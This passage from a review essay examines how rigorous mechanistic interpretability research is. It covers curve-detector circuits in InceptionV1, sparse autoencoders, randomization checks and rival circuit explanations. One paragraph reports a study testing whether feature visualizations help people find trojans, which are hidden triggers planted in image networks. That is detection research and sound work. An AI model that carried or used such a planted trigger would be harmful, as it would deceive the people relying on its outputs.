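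The tests with drawings avoid these labelling problems, since the researchers knew what each image contained. Some simple curves produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Angles made of two straight lines produced weaker responses, which grew stronger as the researchers rounded the corner into a curve. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. But changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the researchers called the neurons fragile.

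### Rebuilding the circuit

In *Curve Circuits*, the researchers tried to show that they understood how the network responds to curves. They wrote a small program that set the weights of an artificial network according to their explanation, without copying the learned weights. Olah (2020) had already described the result in a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. On drawings of curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded much like the originals, although they coped less well with colours and textures.

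Setting a network's weights from an explanation is a demanding test of that explanation, since a vague or mistaken one would be unlikely to produce weights that work. The result shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce roughly the right responses to drawn curves. A different algorithm could produce similar responses, so the evidence that InceptionV1 uses this one comes mainly from reading its weights.

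It is less clear how well the whole network performs with the hand-coded neurons. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, that the researchers inserted these neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. But one of the open problems on the list is how much performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover. The list also includes a warning that image models are outside Nanda's main expertise.

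Researchers could settle this by measuring the network's accuracy with the original neurons, with those neurons switched off, and with the hand-built ones in their place. If the figures were 70%, 69% and 69.8%, for instance, the replacements would recover 80% of the lost accuracy. Without the second figure, 69.8% would be hard to interpret, because even a useless replacement might leave accuracy at 69%, which could be mistaken for a near-complete recovery.

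### Which demands this work meets

The curve studies meet several of the demands in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. The researchers made specific claims, checked them with methods that have different weaknesses, and showed how the neuron behaves across the whole range of its activations. They quantified some of their results and used straight lines and angles as comparisons.

Circuits researchers did not test whether their visualizations help people understand a network. Olah and colleagues distinguish such user studies from their preferred approach, which is to study a network as a natural scientist studies an organism and make true statements about it. Leavitt and Morcos's demand for user studies applies only to methods meant to inform people, but a circuit that only its discoverers can follow would be of limited use.

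The most important gap is that none of the seven arguments tests whether neurons that detect curves also contribute to the network's accuracy. The "strong" hypothesis predicts that removing these neurons, or a curve direction, would lower accuracy. But the network might classify photographs about as well without curve detectors, even if later circle detectors use their signals.

The circuits researchers reported one experiment of the kind Leavitt and Morcos call for, which tested a prediction from a circuit explanation against the network's output. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. In the 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as the explanation predicts. To satisfy Leavitt and Morcos, the experiment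 would also need to measure the drop in accuracy, check that animals facing left were unaffected, and compare the result with the effect of removing other neurons from the same layer.

### The defence of qualitative research

Olah and Jermyn object to judging interpretability by the standards of mature sciences. Researchers in an established field can compare two theories because they have a fairly good idea which theories are plausible. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to explain the Sun's energy could have tested any number of hypotheses, but none would have involved nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at a similar stage, since researchers still dispute whether features are a sensible way to describe a network.

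In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not anticipated such a feature and at first found the neurons confusing. A study that only tested features chosen in advance would probably have missed them.

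Olah and Jermyn also warn that a precise measurement may track the wrong thing. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four sets of data that have the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look very different when plotted. When their own group researched a way of training sparse autoencoders, the summary statistics looked promising until the researchers inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading. The class selectivity index has a similar weakness, since it can be close to zero for a perfect curve detector.

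If researchers cannot always rely on numbers, they need another way to tell a real finding from an illusion. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so complex and detailed that it cannot have come from noise, the measurement or any other source. Their examples include Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope and the weights between curve detectors. They argue that cherry-picking does not undermine such findings, because Hooke's cells were real even if he also looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them.

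That reasoning works for claims that something exists, but not for claims about what is typical, such as the third general claim in *Zoom In*, that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks, but they described their evidence for this claim as anecdotal.

Olah and Jermyn concede that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research. They also agree with much of the case against saliency maps. The structure in some of these maps comes mostly from the original photograph, so researchers need a further argument or experiment to show that those maps reveal anything about the network.

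The weights between curve detectors pass this check more easily, because they are part of the network and researchers can examine them without photographs. Even so, Olah and Jermyn accept that people "could argue over interpretation." Leavitt and Morcos had already objected more broadly that proving something exists rarely shows whether it matters to how the network functions. The history of cells supports them, since Schwann knew that cells were real and still believed that they formed much as crystals do. Rich structure in the weights is a good reason to investigate a circuit, but researchers need an intervention to find out what the circuit does for the network.

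### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept falsifiability as a standard and intuition as a starting point, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to test what a picture suggests before treating it as knowledge. Olah and Jermyn think that a sufficiently striking observation is already a result, and that insisting on hypotheses too early will confine researchers to ideas they already have. Olah and Jermyn have the better argument about whether a pattern exists, but Leavitt and Morcos have the better argument about what it does.

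They also disagree about quantification. Leavitt and Morcos think it protects researchers from seeing what they hope to see, while Olah and Jermyn fear that it can hide the same mistake behind error bars. The 55% figure for the curve neuron illustrates both concerns. It revealed a large remainder that a gallery of strong examples would have hidden, but its meaning depends on one person's labels and on the decision to weight activations by size.

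The hardest disagreement to resolve is whether small claims add up to an account of the whole network. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their rigour limits their scope, and hope that with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. In 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and said that no one understood any non-trivial network. A commenter in an online discussion of *Zoom In* suggested a way to measure how much the missing understanding matters. If researchers understood 95% of a network, they could rebuild that part independently, leave out the other 5% and see how much performance fell. A large drop would mean that performance depended heavily on the part they did not understand.

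## Whether later claims about mechanisms pass such tests

Lee and colleagues, who rated mechanistic hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable, also found three problems with mechanistic claims about causes. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, so its role is unclear. The same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one does.

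They illustrate the problem of competing explanations with a network that translates into Spanish. Suppose that in its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes translations masculine could then represent "doctor" or "male," and only the first would reveal a bias about professions. The training data can't distinguish these explanations, but a sentence about a female doctor could.

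Lee and colleagues argue, without new experiments, that none of four families of methods produces claims that are at once falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give sparse autoencoders a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and a failing mark for reproducibility.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. A valid mechanistic explanation must also concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, and trace causes to effects without gaps. This definition turns Leavitt and Morcos's advice into a requirement but doesn't specify how researchers can meet it.

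Their account of representation, adapted from Harding (2023), is more practical. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network does worse when a researcher removes that information, and if inserting the information where it doesn't belong causes predictable errors. The last condition adds the test of sufficiency missing from Leavitt and Morcos's "strong" hypothesis.

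### Directions instead of neurons

Since *Zoom In*, many researchers have given up on neurons as the basic unit. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or layers. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to search for directions to use instead. They rewrite a layer's activations **x** as a sum:

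**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is a number, never negative, that gives the strength of that feature. The dictionary usually has many times more directions than the layer has units. In the standard version, training minimizes

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term makes activity costly, so most of the z's are zero for any given input.

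In the earlier example of two neurons, a poodle gives activations of (1, 0), a terrier (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). If the dictionary has a direction of length 1 for each, the autoencoder can represent (1, 1) as one unit of poodle plus one of terrier, for a total activity of 2, or as √2 ≈ 1.41 units of car. It favours the lower total, so it recovers the car feature even though that feature has no neuron of its own. But the car feature would also activate for a photograph with both a poodle and a terrier.

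Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to InceptionV1, where circuits researchers had studied curve detectors. The known curve neurons left gaps at some orientations. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers and tested the curve features with drawings like those the circuits researchers had used. Some features closely matched known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron covered.

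Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder mostly split it into two single-curve features, but a third feature still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that this third feature was an error by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger.

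The new curve detectors are good evidence that looking at neurons alone misses features, because the drawings could have shown that the detectors respond to something other than curves. The double-curve result is harder to judge, because the researcher chooses λ without independent evidence of which value gives the right features. Gorton presents these findings as examples, not as a systematic comparison. The study did not remove any directions to see whether accuracy fell, so it shows that curve directions exist but not that the network depends on them.

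If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary listed the network's real units, retraining the autoencoder should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

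Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. They set each autoencoder to the correct total number of directions and the correct number active at a time. Four leading designs all explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Features in real networks may be easier to find than random directions, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right ones.

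*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the method more modestly, as a source of testable hypotheses, a use Leavitt and Morcos accept.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

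*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false findings in research on neural networks. It proposes a check that extends Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test to other methods. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and records a score, then repeats the whole analysis on many copies with random weights. The probability of doing this well by chance is estimated as

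p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 4 out of 100 random copies match the trained network, p = 5/101, or about 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested probes, simple models used to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of movie reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with randomized weights. Words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review, and they leave traces in the activations even when the weights are random. The comparison measures what training adds to those traces, so the result doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment.

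Other findings passed the check. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies. Probes were also used to predict a place's location from its name in another language model, Pythia-160M. The numbers that represent words at the model's input already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after they passed through randomized layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the randomized ones.

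In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. Another language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder and used them to judge whether marked words in a text had activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random numbers in place of words, the scores dropped to nearly chance.

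However, the features differed in a way the scores did not reflect. Features from the random models usually responded to one or a few words in both early and late layers, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports only small similarities between features from a trained model and those from a randomized one. The description scores distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

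Heap and colleagues point out that a random network may preserve structure already in its input. An autoencoder could then describe real structure, and the mistake would be to attribute that structure to learning.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and in another, they did the same to the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a third, they let the directions change during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

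The version with movable directions has more freedom than it seems. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This version could therefore learn a great deal, so its good scores are weaker evidence against the usual tests than good scores from the other two versions.

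### Rival explanations

Suppose a method passes these checks and its explanation fits the network perfectly. Another explanation might fit just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals in a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only A is 1 or only B is:

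| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues found both algorithms in the same network, even though the algorithms have different intermediate steps, which should make it possible to tell from the activations which one the network uses. They matched steps of each algorithm to sets of neurons, then changed the activations to check that the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches in total across the two algorithms. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with 45,543 possible interpretations in total.

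Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a rival explanation, so the 45,543 explanations are not all different ways to compute XOR. A network with spare neurons can run the same algorithm in many places. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so the problem might be milder in networks with less spare capacity. But wider networks had more, and Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

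They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. If two explanations both help a researcher predict and control a network, either may be good enough. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different entities but make identical predictions. This is a good answer when the explanations agree about every case that matters. It doesn't help with the translation network, where "doctor" and "male" fit the training data equally well but require different repairs.

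Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend limiting claims to what the evidence can support. If ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, researchers can claim that the ablation has an effect on the prompts they tried, but not yet that the circuit is the only one responsible. Further work can sometimes settle a dispute. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, and a third that found both were partly right.

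Researchers also need a reliable way to choose between candidate circuits. They often use a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the output matches the full model's when they replace the signals outside a circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated methods had found for four language tasks. The better circuit in each pair was the one that more often reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts (or, for one task, gave an acceptable answer). When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

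The average loss from these wrong choices was at most 2 percentage points. When Geng and colleagues used zeros as replacements, the score was wrong in about 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average loss reached nearly 12 points. They attribute the errors partly to the replacements, which change the conditions in which the circuit operates. For 100 persistent errors, they restored some of the original signals, and in 96 cases the score then favoured the better circuit. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which made success easier, but each repair also had to work on new prompts. Their measure of behaviour also relies on replaced signals, so it is an imperfect standard for deciding which circuit is better.

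In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff studied autoencoders and other networks that stand in for parts of a language model. Replacing one word with a synonym could change about 9 of the 20 most active features in an autoencoder for GPT-2. Some of these changes may be accurate, because such substitutions also changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time.

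Ladner and Althoff then calculated an upper bound on the stand-in's error over a range of inputs, including untested ones. Retraining an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 reduced this bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in place. A smaller bound makes the stand-in more trustworthy as a copy, but it can't show that a feature's label is correct.

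### Whether explanations help people

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. Under this definition, tests with human participants are as relevant to mechanistic explanations as they are to saliency maps.

Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) tested whether feature visualizations could reveal trojans, hidden triggers that someone plants in a network to make it misclassify images. People looked at pictures from nine methods, including four kinds of feature visualization, and tried to pick the trigger from a list. Three of the four kinds did poorly. Even the better methods led people to the right answer less than half the time on average, and people did best when they saw the results of all nine methods together. The same pictures might be more helpful for predicting how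 a network responds to ordinary photographs, because unusual triggers are difficult to find.

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe and test them. In Heap and colleagues' study, the same model wrote and judged the descriptions. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, this automated judging is a proxy that human experiments should validate. Heap and colleagues chose their score because it correlates with an older automated score, which is also a proxy.

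These scores also measure something narrower than the ability to predict what a network will do. Someone who reads that a feature responds to legal terms might predict when it will be active without knowing what the model will write next. A better experiment would ask people to predict the model's outputs after giving each person descriptions from the trained model, descriptions from a randomized copy or no descriptions. Even accurate descriptions could be hard to combine, since studies cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. Joshi and colleagues mention a more encouraging result, in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a network, though learning from a network is different from predicting what it will do.

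### Tests that are too easy

Casper, whom Lan and colleagues cite as an advocate of engineering rigour, objects that a test can be falsifiable and still not be very useful. For example, a researcher might claim that a neuron detects dogs and predict that it will respond more strongly to dogs than to other images. That prediction could fail, but it would also succeed for a neuron that responds to fur, or for one that responds to dogs but is never used by the network. A harder test is to predict what the network will get wrong without the neuron, and a still harder one is to use the explanation to find or repair a fault.

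A test is especially weak if it measures what the method is trained to optimize. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations, and three of the designs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test did this fairly well while missing more than 90% of the true features.

Casper would judge explanations by how useful they are for practical tasks. Applying this standard too early would rule out discoveries such as the curve detectors, which had no immediate use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its own framework because such work generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

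Practical tests need controls too. Suppose people identify a trojan's trigger 40% of the time after seeing a visualization. To tell whether the visualization helped, researchers would also need to know how often people choose that trigger after seeing a visualization of a network without the trojan.
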